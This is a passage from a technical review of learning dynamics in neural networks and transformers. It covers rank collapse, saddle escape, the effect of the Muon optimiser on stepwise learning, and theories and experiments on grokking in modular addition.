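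The key and query matrices grow exponentially along the singular directions of $F$. If the two largest singular values of $F$ are 2 and 1, the weaker component has grown 100-fold by the time the stronger one has grown 10,000-fold. If the largest singular value is unique, both matrices therefore approach rank 1 when divided by their norms. This *rank collapse* may remain incomplete, because the equations hold only while the keys and queries are small. If both components start at 0.01 and the second singular value is 90% of the first, the second component is still about 63% of the first when the first reaches 1.

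The assumption that the other weights converge is harder to justify. With the exponential loss, they can converge to a useful solution only if uniform attention fails to separate the classes. Otherwise they keep growing, and the margin starts growing before attention has learned anything. Chen and Luo therefore offer an alternative assumption, that only the directions of these weights and the leading part of the loss converge.

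In the synthetic task, with AdamW as the optimiser, the loss fell quickly and then reached a long plateau. The singular vectors of the value and feed-forward matrices hardly changed from one measurement to the next, although a slow drift over many steps would give the same result. During the plateau, the effective rank of the keys and queries dropped sharply.

### Deeper networks

The escape time of $1/\epsilon$ in the softmax model reflects the three small matrices that multiply the signal. Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, prove a general law of this kind for fully connected networks with smooth activations such as tanh or GELU, squared loss and a single output. Suppose the first $r$ layers start at scale $\epsilon$ and the rest at scale 1. Up to constants, the time to leave the first saddle is

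$$\frac1\Gamma\ \ (r=1),\qquad \frac{\log(1/\epsilon)}{\Gamma}\ \ (r=2),\qquad \frac{\epsilon^{-(r-2)}}{\Gamma}\ \ (r\ge3),$$

where $\Gamma=\lVert\mathbb E[yx]\rVert$ measures the correlation between input and target. With $\Gamma=1$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, two small layers give 4.6, three give 100 and four give 10,000. Twelve small layers would give $10^{20}$, so a deep plain network with tiny weights in every layer would never start learning in practice. Layers that start at ordinary scale change only the constants.

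In ReLU networks, gradient flow keeps the difference between the squared norms of neighbouring layers constant. For other activations, this difference changes at a rate that depends on $z\sigma'(z)-\sigma(z)$, the error in Euler's identity for $\sigma$. Near zero this error is tiny, so the layers stay almost balanced throughout the first escape, and the proof uses this approximate balance in place of the conservation law.

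Rawal and DeWeese also find an exception to learning one feature at a time. If the target is a sum of several nonlinear features, the features' first-order contributions all grow together, in proportions fixed from the start. With a single output, the network initially learns only one combined direction, $\mathbb E[yx]$. Their analysis ends with the first escape, so it doesn't rule out that later drops in the loss separate the features.

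*Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2025) studies the direction in which the weights of a deep ReLU network leave zero. Near zero, the loss is homogeneous apart from a constant, so the weights first turn towards a fixed direction and then grow along it, much as they do at the end of training on a homogeneous network. In the fastest escape direction, the later layers have nearly rank 1. The largest singular value in layer $\ell$ exceeds every other by a factor of order $\ell^{1/4}$, and the ReLUs have less effect in deeper layers. The first layers can have higher rank, and Bantzis and colleagues construct a dataset on which the first weight matrix has rank 2 and all the others have rank 1.

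The bound is weak at ordinary depths. Let $R$ be the largest escape speed allowed by the norms of the data and the output gradient, divided by the actual escape speed. At $R=1.1$ the bound starts to restrict the rank only after layer 18, and at $R=2$ only after layer 449. The bound also applies to the fastest escape direction, but gradient flow may leave the saddle along a slower one. Bantzis and colleagues conjecture that later saddles raise the *bottleneck rank*, the smallest number of dimensions through which the network's function can be factored.

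### Muon removes the steps

All these proofs use gradient flow. Muon gives every singular direction of a matrix's gradient the same step size, so a weak gradient does not slow learning in any direction. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) shows how this affects stepwise learning. Its theory uses *spectral gradient descent*, which is Muon without the running average and with an exact singular value decomposition.

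In a two-layer linear network that starts near zero, the singular values of each factor grow in proportion to time, so those of the product grow like $t^2$. A target singular value of 1 is learned by time 1 and one of 4 by time 2. Gradient flow learns the larger one first, with a plateau before the smaller. In linear attention, three factors grow together, all the heads learn at once, and the weights do not pass near saddles. A component with variance $\lambda$ takes a time proportional to $\lambda^{-1/3}$, so with variances of 8 and 1, the weaker component takes twice as long as the stronger. Under gradient flow from the same initial norm, the wait for the weaker component would be 64 times as long as for the stronger. This attention result assumes as many heads as input dimensions and initial weights aligned with the principal components.

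Learning in steps can help a network find structure that several tasks share. Dragutinović and colleagues trained a linear network on 14 of the 49 possible pairings of seven kinds of input with seven kinds of output. All the pairings shared the same underlying rule. Stochastic gradient descent found a hidden layer of approximate rank 4, the dimension of the rule, and also solved the unseen pairings. Spectral gradient descent fitted the 14 pairings equally well but failed on the others.

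A small softmax transformer with two layers and two heads per layer behaved similarly. It was trained to continue sequences that move around a cycle of eight numbers by a fixed skip of 1, 2, 3, −1 or −3. With stochastic gradient descent, the model handled the unseen skip of −2 nearly as well as the trained skip of 2. With Muon, it did poorly on −2 and used its heads more equally. Presenting the data in a set order did not help Muon, but forcing the weights to learn in a set order did, which is good evidence that the order of learning matters.

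But learning the strongest feature first is not always an advantage. Dragutinović and colleagues added a pixel to each image of a handwritten digit, and the pixel's position revealed the label. When the pixel was faint, stochastic gradient descent learned to recognise digits without the pixel better than Muon did, but Muon did better when the pixel was bright enough to be the stronger feature.

The choice of optimiser can also change the steps without removing them. Gangavarapu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization*, study sharpness-aware minimisation, which computes each gradient at weights shifted slightly in the direction that increases the loss. In linear attention, this method spaces the drops in loss more evenly than gradient descent does.

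### Tests on full transformers

Normalisation changes the argument for plateaus because scale-invariant weights have larger gradients when they are smaller. But plateaus remain possible if the token embeddings have ordinary size and only the attention matrices are small. Each head's output then contains the product of two small matrices, and the gradient with respect to each matrix vanishes as both approach zero.

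Boix-Adserà and colleagues ran the broadest test, training vision transformers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the larger image collection ImageNet, and GPT-2 on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They trained all the layers with Adam and cross-entropy. Because random initial weights of ordinary size have high rank, the researchers measured the *stable rank* of the difference between current and initial weights, for both the key-query matrix and the value-output product. Stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. For example, singular values of 10, 1, 1 and 1 give a stable rank of 1.03.

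The stable rank of the change in the weights rose gradually during training and stayed low compared with that of the initial weights. On CIFAR-10, the effect appeared with layer normalisation and standard initialisation, and was stronger with smaller initial weights. So the bias towards low-rank changes also appears in realistic transformers. There is weaker evidence that the rank increases one at a time, because a smooth rise in stable rank averaged over heads does not show whether each head gains rank in separate steps.

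Chen and Luo's test on real text is closer to the stepwise theory but further from practice. They trained a two-layer transformer with GELU and residual connections on WikiText, from small initial weights and without layer normalisation. In both layers, the value and feed-forward weights condensed first while the keys and queries hardly changed. The loss then reached a plateau, and the keys and queries collapsed in rank. This order matches their theory, although the theory covers only one layer and two classes.

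Other evidence concerns what a model learns rather than the rank of its weights. *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* (2024) examines interactions between tokens. An interaction's degree is the number of tokens that act jointly. According to Gangavarapu and colleagues' summary of the result, transformers learn low-degree interactions before high-degree ones. This supports the idea that transformers learn simple structure before complex structure, but it does not require saddles. Low-degree interactions could have stronger gradients, so the model would learn them sooner even if the loss fell smoothly.

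## Memorising first, generalising later

In grokking, a network reaches good test accuracy long after perfect training accuracy, often after ten times as many steps. Power and colleagues first reported this in 2022, in small transformers trained on arithmetic. The standard test case is *modular addition*, where the network must find the remainder of $a+b$ after division by $p$. Here $a$ and $b$ are integers between 0 and $p-1$, and $p$ is usually a prime such as 97 or 113. Researchers train on a random fraction of the $p^2$ possible pairs and test on the rest. Margin theory makes separate predictions about the final solution and the delay, and the evidence for the two is very different.

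### One frequency per neuron

What does a network with the largest possible margin look like on this task? Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, found the exact answer for two-layer networks whose hidden neurons square their input:

$$f(\theta;a,b)=\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big(u_i(a)+v_i(b)\big)^2\,w_i.$$

Neuron $i$ has a weight $u_i(a)$ for each possible first number, a weight $v_i(b)$ for each possible second number, and a vector $w_i$ with one output weight per possible answer. The network is homogeneous of degree 3. The theorem measures its size in the $L_{2,3}$ norm,

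$$\lVert\theta\rVert_{2,3}=\Big(\sum_i\lVert\omega_i\rVert^3\Big)^{1/3},$$

where $\omega_i$ contains all the weights of neuron $i$.

If the network has at least $4(p-1)$ neurons and the training set contains all $p^2$ pairs, every maximum-margin network has the same structure. The weights of each neuron are cosine waves with a single frequency $\zeta$,

$$u(a)=r\cos\!\big(\phi_u+\tfrac{2\pi\zeta a}{p}\big),\quad v(b)=r\cos\!\big(\phi_v+\tfrac{2\pi\zeta b}{p}\big),\quad w(c)=r\cos\!\big(\phi_u+\phi_v+\tfrac{2\pi\zeta c}{p}\big),$$

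and each frequency from 1 to $(p-1)/2$ occurs in at least one neuron.

The proof uses an upper bound that is easier to maximise than the margin. On each pair, replace the highest wrong score by the average wrong score, and then replace the smallest margin by the average over all pairs. Neither change can lower the value. The bound is now a sum over neurons, and each neuron contributes

$$\frac{2}{(p-1)p^2}\sum_{j\ne0}\hat u(j)\,\hat v(j)\,\hat w(-j),$$

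where $\hat u(j)$ is the discrete Fourier transform of $u$, which measures how strongly $u$ oscillates at frequency $j$. Each term multiplies three amplitudes. A frequency with a share $s$ of the neuron's squared norm can therefore contribute at most in proportion to $s^{3/2}$. Two frequencies with half each reach only $2\cdot0.5^{3/2}\approx0.71$ of what one frequency reaches alone, so the best neurons have just one.

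The margin equals the bound only if all pairs have the same margin and all wrong answers score the same. Eight neurons with frequency $\zeta$ can together give answer $c$ a score proportional to $\cos(2\pi\zeta(a+b-c)/p)$. Summed over all the frequencies, these cosines add up to $(p-1)/2$ for the right answer and $-\tfrac12$ for every wrong one. No smaller set of frequencies gives all the wrong answers the same score. For $p=113$, the right answer scores only 0.0015 higher than the best wrong answer with a single frequency, but 1.009 higher with all 56 frequencies sharing the same budget of weights.

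This argument depends on the unusual $L_{2,3}$ norm. A neuron's contribution to the output grows with the cube of its size, and so does the amount it adds to the cubed norm, so the average margin is the same whether one neuron or many carry a wave. With the Euclidean norm, one large neuron would have a better average margin than several small ones, and the proof would fail. Because gradient flow favours the Euclidean norm in Lyu and Li's theorem, Morwani and colleagues added an explicit penalty on the $L_{2,3}$ norm to the loss. As such a penalty shrinks to zero, the networks that minimise the penalised loss approach the maximum margin.

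The trained networks came close to the predicted margin, with almost all of each neuron's Fourier power at one frequency. The theorem does not cover ReLU networks with an ordinary Euclidean penalty, but the prediction held approximately there too, with the strongest frequency typically having about 90% of the power.

A more serious limitation is that the theorem's training set contains every pair, leaving none to test on. The theorem explains the form of the solution, but not why training on, say, 40% of the pairs should produce it.

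### More inputs, and transformers

Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers*, extend the theorem to sums of $k$ numbers. Each neuron raises its input to the power $k$, the norm becomes $L_{2,k+1}$, and the network needs a width of

$$m\ge2^{2k-2}(p-1).$$

Each additional number therefore quadruples the required width, although the condition may be stricter than necessary. For $k=4$ and $p=47$, the condition requires 2,944 neurons. Li, Liang and colleagues trained a network of that width on half of the 4.9 million possible inputs. Nearly every neuron ended up with a single frequency, and the neurons were spread almost evenly over all 23 frequencies.

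There is no such theorem for transformers, only observations. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues analysed a trained one-layer transformer and found that its embeddings stored numbers as sines and cosines, which the later layers combined into waves in $a+b$. The transformer relied mainly on a few frequencies, whereas the maximum-margin theorem requires all of them. Li, Liang and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with 160 heads on sums of four numbers modulo 31, and its key-query matrices looked like two-dimensional cosine waves. This resembles the two-layer result, but nobody has shown that these matrices maximise a margin. According to *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026), McCracken and colleagues claim that both kinds of network implement the same abstract algorithm.

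Li, Liang and colleagues also found that grokking in two-layer transformers became weaker as the number of inputs, $k$, rose from 2 to 5. They suggest that when the sums are harder, the model is less able to fit the data without learning features. But to keep the datasets similar in size, they also lowered the modulus from 97 to 5, so the number of inputs may not be the cause.

### From a kernel solution to a large margin

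The delay needs a separate explanation. Lyu and colleagues attribute it to a change of implicit bias during training. Their networks start from large weights $\alpha\bar\theta$, chosen so that the initial output is zero for every input, and train with a small weight decay $\lambda$. At first, weight decay shrinks the weights to about $\alpha e^{-\lambda t}\bar\theta$ while their direction hardly changes. If the network is homogeneous of degree $M$, its output is then approximately

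$$f(\theta;x)\approx(\alpha e^{-\lambda t})^{M}\,\langle\nabla f(\bar\theta;x),\,\delta\rangle,$$

where $\delta$ is the small change in direction. As long as the factor in front is large, a tiny $\delta$ is enough to fit the training data. The network behaves like a linear classifier on the fixed features $\nabla f(\bar\theta;x)$, which is the lazy model mentioned earlier. This ends when the factor has fallen to about 1, at time

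$$t\approx\frac{\log\alpha}{\lambda},$$

or after $(\log\alpha)/(\eta\lambda)$ steps with learning rate $\eta$. From then on, fitting the data requires larger changes in direction, and the network moves towards a solution with a large margin for its norm.

Lyu and colleagues prove this for binary classification with twice-differentiable networks and the exponential loss, in the limit of large $\alpha$. The initial features must separate the data, and $\lambda$ must shrink as a power of $\alpha$. For any constant $c$ between 0 and 1, the network at time $(1-c)(\log\alpha)/\lambda$ computes the maximum-margin classifier on the fixed features. By time $(1+c)(\log\alpha)/\lambda$, its weights are close in direction to a KKT point of the Euclidean margin problem. The change is sharp only relative to the wait before it. For $\alpha=100$ and $\lambda=10^{-4}$, $(\log\alpha)/\lambda$ is about 46,000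 units of time, and $c=0.1$ gives a window of about 9,200.

The *diagonal linear network* $f=\sum_k(u_k^2-v_k^2)x_k$ shows how the change can affect test accuracy. Early in training, it favours the linear classifier with the largest Euclidean margin, which tends to use many coordinates. Later, it favours a small sum of absolute coefficients, and hence few coordinates. If the labels depend on only 3 of 100,000 coordinates, standard bounds require about 300,000 examples in the early phase and about 100 in the late one, ignoring constants. With 256 examples, the network fitted its training data quickly, and its test accuracy later jumped to 100%. The proof covers the early phase completely, but for the late phase it guarantees only a KKT point, which may not be the sparsest solution.

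The late bias can also make a classifier worse. When Lyu and colleagues drew the labels from a classifier with a large Euclidean margin, the same network's test accuracy first reached 100% and then fell to nearly 50%. They call this *misgrokking*. The theory predicts that the solution will change, but whether the change helps depends on the data.

The late phase is better understood in *matrix completion*, the task of filling in the missing entries of a low-rank matrix. Early in training with squared loss, a factorised model fits the known entries and sets the others to zero. Given enough known entries, Lyu and colleagues prove that gradient flow with weight decay eventually reaches a global minimum close to the true matrix. In an experiment on a 97-by-97 multiplication table with 5% of the entries known, the training loss fell within about 10 steps, but the test loss fell only after about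 a million. The formula $(\log\alpha)/(\eta\lambda)$ gives 230,000 steps for this run, so it predicts a long delay but underestimates it about fourfold.

For modular addition, Lyu and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU network on 40% of the pairs for $p=97$. It fitted all the training pairs within a million steps and generalised after roughly ten million. In this run, weight decay alone shrinks the weights by a factor of $e$ every $1/(\eta\lambda)=5$ million steps, so the delay is about as long as expected, although the theorem doesn't cover ReLU networks. Larger initial weights lengthened the delay. Stronger weight decay shortened it, until the decay became too strong for the network to fit the data. Without weight decay, the network still generalised eventually, but gradually. Slow margin growth can therefore lead to generalisation by itself, but the sudden jump in test accuracy depends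 on weight decay.

### Features that grow from a leftover error

The theory of Lyu and colleagues gives a time at which the features have to change, but it does not describe the new features on modular addition. Tian (2025) describes them for two-layer networks with squared loss in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*. He divides training into three stages: lazy learning, independent feature learning and interactive feature learning.

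In the lazy stage, the output layer fits the labels using random hidden features. Without weight decay, a wide enough network can fit them exactly, and then no error remains to train the hidden layer. Weight decay keeps the output weights slightly too small, which leaves an error. Let $F$ contain the activations of the hidden neurons, with one row per training pair, and let $\tilde Y$ contain the labels with their average subtracted. For small $\lambda$, the gradient that reaches the hidden layer is proportional to

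$$\lambda\,\tilde Y\tilde Y^{\top}F.$$

Weight decay thus sets the speed of feature learning.

Column $i$ of this gradient depends only on neuron $i$, so in the independent stage the neurons do not influence one another. Each neuron, with incoming weights $w$, climbs the *energy function*

$$\mathcal E(w)=\tfrac12\big\lVert\tilde Y^{\top}\sigma(Xw)\big\rVert^2,$$

where the rows of $X$ are the training inputs. The product inside the norm adds up the neuron's activation over all pairs with the same answer, so the energy is high when the activation varies strongly with the answer. With squared activations, all $p^2$ pairs and weights of fixed length, Tian proves that every local maximum for odd $p$ is a single-frequency wave. The dynamics therefore lead to the same kind of neuron as margin maximisation, even though the loss is different and no margin appears in the derivation.

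The interactive stage begins once several neurons have learned features. Neurons with similar activations push each other apart. When the network has learned some frequencies, the energy function changes so that only the unlearned ones remain as maxima. This resembles the stepwise frequency learning from small initial weights, except that here every frequency starts with the same maximum energy.

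Unlike the maximum-margin theorem, Tian's theory covers incomplete training data. The single-frequency maxima remain with high probability if a random training set has at least a constant times $p\log p$ pairs. Ignoring the constant, this is a fraction $(\log p)/p$ of all pairs, which falls from 6.0% at $p=71$ to 3.8% at $p=127$. In experiments, the boundary between memorising and generalising followed this curve closely. Near the boundary, both kinds of solution can exist. Training with Adam on 20% of the pairs for $p=127$ produced Fourier features at learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002, but memorising features with a higher energy at 0.005.

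Other measurements fit the proposed order of events. For $p=71$ and 40% of the pairs, the output weights changed before the hidden weights, and the network grokked with weight decay but not without it. The latter result differs from Lyu and colleagues' run without weight decay, probably because of the loss. Squared error has no gradient after an exact fit, whereas cross-entropy always has some. Tian regards weight decay as sufficient but not necessary, since anything that keeps giving the hidden layer a useful gradient could start feature learning.

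Tian also sketches an extension of the account to deeper stacks of fully connected layers with homogeneous activations such as ReLU. While the upper layers are still random, they pass down a noisy version of the same gradient, so the lowest layer learns first and each higher layer follows once its input becomes useful. Residual connections would help by giving the lower layers a cleaner signal. The sketch assumes random upper layers and covers only the first two stages. Tian leaves the interactive stage to future work and does not treat attention. His theory also does not predict when the transitions occur, even in two-layer networks.

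### A clock that many theories share

Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, supply a time scale for a similar mechanism. For a homogeneous network of degree $M$ with squared loss, let $\Lambda$ be the strength with which the current features can change the output in a given direction. If the features stay fixed, weight decay leaves a fraction

$$\frac{M\lambda}{\Lambda+M\lambda}$$

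of the target in that direction unlearned. With $M=2$ and $\lambda=0.01$, this is 2% for a strong direction with $\Lambda=1$ and 50% for a weak one with $\Lambda=0.02$. The leftover error then strengthens the weak directions that the task needs. In a simplified model with one such direction, this takes a number of steps proportional to $1/(\eta\lambda)$. Held-out accuracy can still jump, because a smoothly growing feature changes a prediction only when the margin of that example crosses zero.

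Pracher and colleagues tested the scaling on large grids of learning rates and weight decays. It held for both a two-layer network and a one-block transformer, which is not homogeneous. This is useful evidence about transformers, but it does not distinguish between the theories because, as Pracher and colleagues point out, linear models with fixed features can grok on the same time scale. In the solvable model of *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (2026), for instance, the component that spoils generalisation decays at a rate of about $\eta\lambda/(1-\beta)$ per step, where $\beta$ is the momentum. A delay proportional to $1/(\eta\lambda)$ therefore shows that weight decay controls the timing, but not whether the network has moved from lazy to feature learning.

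### Where layer normalisation sits

A better test is to examine the features themselves. In *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias*, Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026) trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113 with cross-entropy and AdamW, varying only the position of layer normalisation. The input has three tokens, $a$, $b$ and an equals sign, and the model answers at the equals sign. They counted a model as having generalised when its test loss fell below 0.01.

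| Layer normalisation applied to | Speed of generalisation |
|---|---|
| feed-forward input | fastest |
| feed-forward and attention inputs | second |
| all attention inputs | only slightly faster than without normalisation |
| value input only | much faster than without normalisation, slower than on the feed-forward input |
| query and key inputs only | did not generalise within 10,000 epochs |

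How quickly a model fitted the training pairs did not predict how soon it generalised. The four main variants had no normalisation, or had it on the feed-forward input, the attention inputs or both. All four ended with periodic embeddings, so the position of the normalisation changed when the models found a Fourier solution but not whether they found one. Three-layer transformers behaved similarly, as did models with a normalisation that does not subtract the mean.

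Singh and colleagues trace the benefit to the feed-forward part. During training without layer normalisation, they repeatedly measured what the training loss would be if they divided every feed-forward input by its length. This loss was far higher than the actual training loss while the model was memorising, and it fell as the model generalised. The memorising solution therefore depended on the lengths of these vectors, and normalising the feed-forward input prevents the model from using them. Normalising only the values prevents this only in part, because the residual connection still carries unnormalised vectors into the feed-forward part.

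By contrast, normalising the inputs to the queries and keys made attention more concentrated, which is a disadvantage here because the last token needs information from both $a$ and $b$. This agrees with the earlier result on transitive inference, where concentrated attention reduced the margin.

Neither Lyu and colleagues' theory nor Tian's predicts this ordering, since neither includes normalisation or attention. Both predict that higher learning rates and stronger weight decay shorten the delay, and this held in the transformers without layer normalisation. The evidence for an early lazy phase is weaker. Singh and colleagues tracked the effective rank of the final hidden vectors on the training pairs, roughly the number of directions those vectors use. It changed throughout training, including during memorisation, and the variants that compressed their features earlier also generalised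 earlier. They conclude that these transformers learn features all along.

This finding suggests that grokking in a transformer can happen without the long lazy phase on which the theorem of Lyu and colleagues depends. It does not contradict the theorem, which assumes very large initial weights and a homogeneous network, among other things. However, a changing rank is only indirect evidence about laziness. A direct test would compare the trained model with a linear model on its initial features.

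### A confounded control

Earlier evidence for the lazy phase came partly from changing the *readout scale*, a constant $\alpha$ that multiplies the network's output. A larger $\alpha$ lets small changes in the weights produce large changes in the output, which should make training lazier. Tanishq Kumar and colleagues found in 2023 that a larger $\alpha$ also delayed generalisation. They trained with squared loss and ordinary gradient descent, where the gradient grows roughly in proportion to $\alpha^2$, so they set the learning rate to $\eta_0/\alpha^2$ to keep the steps comparable.

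With cross-entropy and AdamW, this correction creates the problem it is meant to prevent. The derivative of cross-entropy with respect to the output is the difference between predicted probabilities and labels, which is bounded, so the gradient grows only about as fast as $\alpha$. Adam's running averages $m$ and $v$ then gain factors of $\alpha$ and $\alpha^2$, which cancel in its update:

$$\Delta\theta\approx-\eta\,\frac{\alpha\,m}{\sqrt{\alpha^2v}}=-\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt v}.$$

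Early in training, the steps are already about the same size for every $\alpha$. At $\alpha=2$, dividing the learning rate by 4 cuts both the step size and the weight decay to a quarter, because common implementations of AdamW multiply the decay by the learning rate too. If the delay is proportional to $1/(\eta\lambda)$, it becomes four times as long even if the training is no lazier.

In experiments by Singh and colleagues, the effect of the readout scale $\alpha$ depended on the learning rate. With the learning rate $\eta_0/\alpha^2$, a larger scale delayed generalisation, as the lazy theory predicts. With a constant learning rate of 0.001, update sizes stayed comparable early in training, and larger scales generalised sooner. In that setting $\alpha$ acts like an inverse temperature, changing the softmax's confidence for the same weights. The readout scale is therefore not a clean control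 for laziness in transformers trained this way, though this objection does not apply to the original experiments, which used squared loss.

### Weight norm, step size or flatness?

Weight decay also lowers the weight norm, and some explanations of grokking treat the norm itself as the cause. Ziming Liu and colleagues proposed that networks generalise in a narrow range of norms, the *Goldilocks zone*, which a network with large initial weights takes a long time to reach. Lyu and colleagues object that in a homogeneous network every classifier can be represented at every norm, so a smaller norm does not by itself rule out memorising solutions. Varma and colleagues reverse cause and effect. They argue that a generalising circuit produces the same scores with smaller weights than a memorising one, so weight decay can reduce the norm once the network has found the generalising circuit. This is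 close to margin theory, since producing the same scores with a smaller norm gives a larger normalised margin.

Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, trained a transformer with one attention block on 20% of the pairs for addition modulo 117. They wanted to separate the norm of the weights from the *effective learning rate*, so in half of the runs they periodically rescaled the weights to keep their norm roughly constant. The effective learning rate is the step size relative to the weights, so it rises as they shrink. For Adam and scale-invariant weights it is about $\eta/\lVert\theta\rVert$.

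Without layer normalisation, the runs with constant norm generalised quickly and consistently, while those with a free norm needed strong weight decay to do the same. Grokking therefore does not require the norm to fall, and Lyu and colleagues' explanation, in which the delay ends when the weights have shrunk enough, does not cover every case. The result is still compatible with margin maximisation, because the normalised margin can rise through changes in the weights' direction alone.

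With layer normalisation, by contrast, runs with a constant norm failed to generalise even at high effective learning rates. Lyle and colleagues attribute this failure to the normalisation layer, which enlarges the inputs to attention and so makes attention too sharp. Applying weight decay to the layer's gains restored generalisation. The failure matches the harm that Singh and colleagues saw from normalising only queries and keys, so fast feature learning is not enough for generalisation if the attention pattern cannot adapt.

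Lyle and colleagues could also trigger grokking by raising the learning rate. They first trained for several hundred thousand steps at a rate too low for generalisation. Raising the rate to 0.01 then rapidly changed the features and led to high test accuracy, whereas raising it to 0.001 did neither. Because the researchers changed the rate themselves, this is strong evidence that the step size can control the delay before generalisation, but it does not explain why the new features generalise.

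Flat minima are another possible explanation for grokking, because weight decay and normalisation can together favour them, as described earlier. *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* (2026) tests this on a one-layer transformer trained on addition modulo 113. With weight decay, all five runs grokked, after an average of about 5,500 epochs. With sharpness-aware minimisation, which directly seeks flat regions, no run grokked at any of five settings, and average validation accuracy stayed between 31% and 43%. The largest curvature averaged 0.055 with weight decay and was between 0.0001 and 0.002 with sharpness-aware minimisation. By this measure, the solutions that generalised were sharper, so flatness alone does not explain grokking here.

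### Generalising while the loss stays high

The margin theorems describe a network whose loss goes to zero, but a network can generalise before that happens. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, trained two-layer ReLU networks on addition modulo 31 with weight decay and steps of fixed length. They updated the hidden layer with a simplified form of Muon and the output layer with normalised gradients. Between updates 4,500 and 12,000, all 20 runs classified every training pair correctly, and their training loss varied by less than 8%. Over the same period, held-out accuracy rose from zero to above 90%.

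The features improved before the network's predictions did. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan repeatedly fitted a new output layer to the training pairs, without installing it in the network. This separate layer reached 90% held-out accuracy more than 3,000 updates before the network did. Part of the delay therefore came from the network's own output layer, which was not yet using features that were already good enough.

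They also found that the share of the variation in hidden activations that depends only on $a+b$ rose from about 2% to 12%. This share is only 40% even in Morwani and colleagues' maximum-margin network, because squaring a sum of waves also produces waves in $a-b$, $2a$ and $2b$. The trained networks could thus generalise with features far less specialised than that network's, although the comparison is rough because the trained networks used ReLU instead of squaring.

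Kumar and Sankaranarayanan prove that such progress is possible at almost any level of confidence, but only for specially constructed starting weights. In one theorem, for primes $p \geq 101$ and sufficiently wide networks, the average training loss stays within 0.0201 of $\log p$, the loss of a uniform guess, while held-out accuracy rises from zero to one. Every training margin is positive but tiny, and the loss never comes near the threshold at which Lyu and Li's theorem begins to apply.

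A one-block transformer trained with the same kind of updates showed a similar separation at $p=89$ and $p=113$. It classified all its training pairs correctly at every recorded checkpoint while its training loss rose and its held-out accuracy approached one. A two-block transformer did the same until its held-out accuracy had risen, then began to misclassify some training pairs. The output gain was slowly shrinking in these runs, which reduces the unnormalised margin without changing any prediction. The normalised margin may therefore have grown even as the loss rose, but we can't tell from the loss and accuracy curves alone.
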